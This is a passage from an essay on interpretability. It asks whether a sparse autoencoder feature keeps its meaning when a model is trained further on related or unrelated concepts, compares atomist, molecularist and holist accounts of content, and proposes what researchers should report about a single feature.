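| Share of new salt passages that activate the feature | 92% | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Share of near misses that activate it | 4% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Original ten nearest neighbours that remain | 10 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Rise in the probability of "salty" when researchers activate it | 12 points | 12 points | 11 points | 12 points |
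| Rise in the probability of "pepper" when researchers activate it | 2 points | 2 points | 15 points | 2 points |

Training on air conditioning made no more difference than the control did. After training on pepper, the feature still detected salt just as well, but it had lost half of its old neighbours and now made "pepper" much more likely.

Real models might show a similar contrast. Yao and colleagues trained models on each concept alongside 100 others and measured how well the models learned it. In GPT-2 Large, the average probability of the right answer was 0.575 when the other concepts were closely related and 0.759 when they were only weakly related. Three other models showed the same pattern. The study measured knowledge of facts rather than the contents of features, but it suggests that learning about pepper would disturb a model's concept of salt more than learning about air conditioning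 would.

The three accounts would interpret the possible results differently:

| Result | Atomist | Molecularist | Holist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes more than in the control | Same content | Same content | Same or nearly the same content, as far as the measurements go |
| Only the neighbours change | Same content | Same content, unless relations within the group have changed | Somewhat different content, if nearness helps to fix content |
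| The same texts activate the feature, but its effect on output changes | Same content in a new role | New content, if the change involves the group | New content, which may still be similar to the old |
| The feature also becomes active on pepper | Broader content, or the old content with new errors | New content, if relations within the group have changed | New content, though perhaps only slightly different |

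If pepper belongs to the group that fixes the content of "salt", a molecularist would say that training on pepper changed that content and training on air conditioning did not. A holist who counts every relation would say that both changed it, because the copy trained on air conditioning has new links between cooling and other things, some of which may lead to salt.

### Where the data run out

In the pepper copy, the atomist says that the feature still means salt but has a new role, while the holist says that its content has changed. They disagree about whether a feature's role is part of its content. Both accept every number in the table, so measuring the feature more precisely would not settle this.

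Experiments can settle many related questions, such as whether the label still predicts the feature's activity, which effects have changed, and whether the changes exceed those in the control. They can also test a molecularist's claim that most of the change stays within a particular group.

According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), a state represents something only if later processing is sensitive to what the state is about. On this view, if the model's later layers came to use the salt feature only as a sign that a text is a recipe, the feature might no longer represent salt, even if it detected salt perfectly. Experiments could show that the use had changed, but not whether representing salt requires later processing to be sensitive to salt.

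Testing which labels best predict a model's behaviour would not settle the matter either. If labels that describe a feature's role did better than labels that describe only what activates it, that would be a strong reason to report the role. But an atomist could report the role as a separate fact that doesn't change the feature's content.

### What to report about a single feature

Researchers can report a finding fully without choosing an account of content, as long as readers can see which claims depend on one. A careful report should state:

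- **The vehicle:** the model, the layer, the size and design of the SAE, and whether the feature recurs with another random seed.
- **What activates it:** how well the label predicts activity on new texts at low, medium and high strength, compared with guessing, how many texts that fit the label fail to activate the feature, and how it responds to near misses.
- **What it does:** the intervention, its strength relative to the feature's normal range, the prompts, and any effects on other subjects.
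- **Its relations:** which other features the researchers tested with it, how they chose them, and what they left unchanged.
- **How far the finding extends:** the contexts, versions and models they tested, with a degree of match and a baseline for any comparison.
- **What "represents" means:** the account of content behind the word, or a weaker verb such as "responds to" if the evidence supports only that.

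The evidence on feature 3,450 supports a statement like this: "In this one-layer model and dictionary, the feature responds mainly to Arabic script, especially when strongly active. Setting it to zero while leaving the other features in place makes the model worse at predicting that script. We do not know whether it represents the script or a block of Unicode characters."
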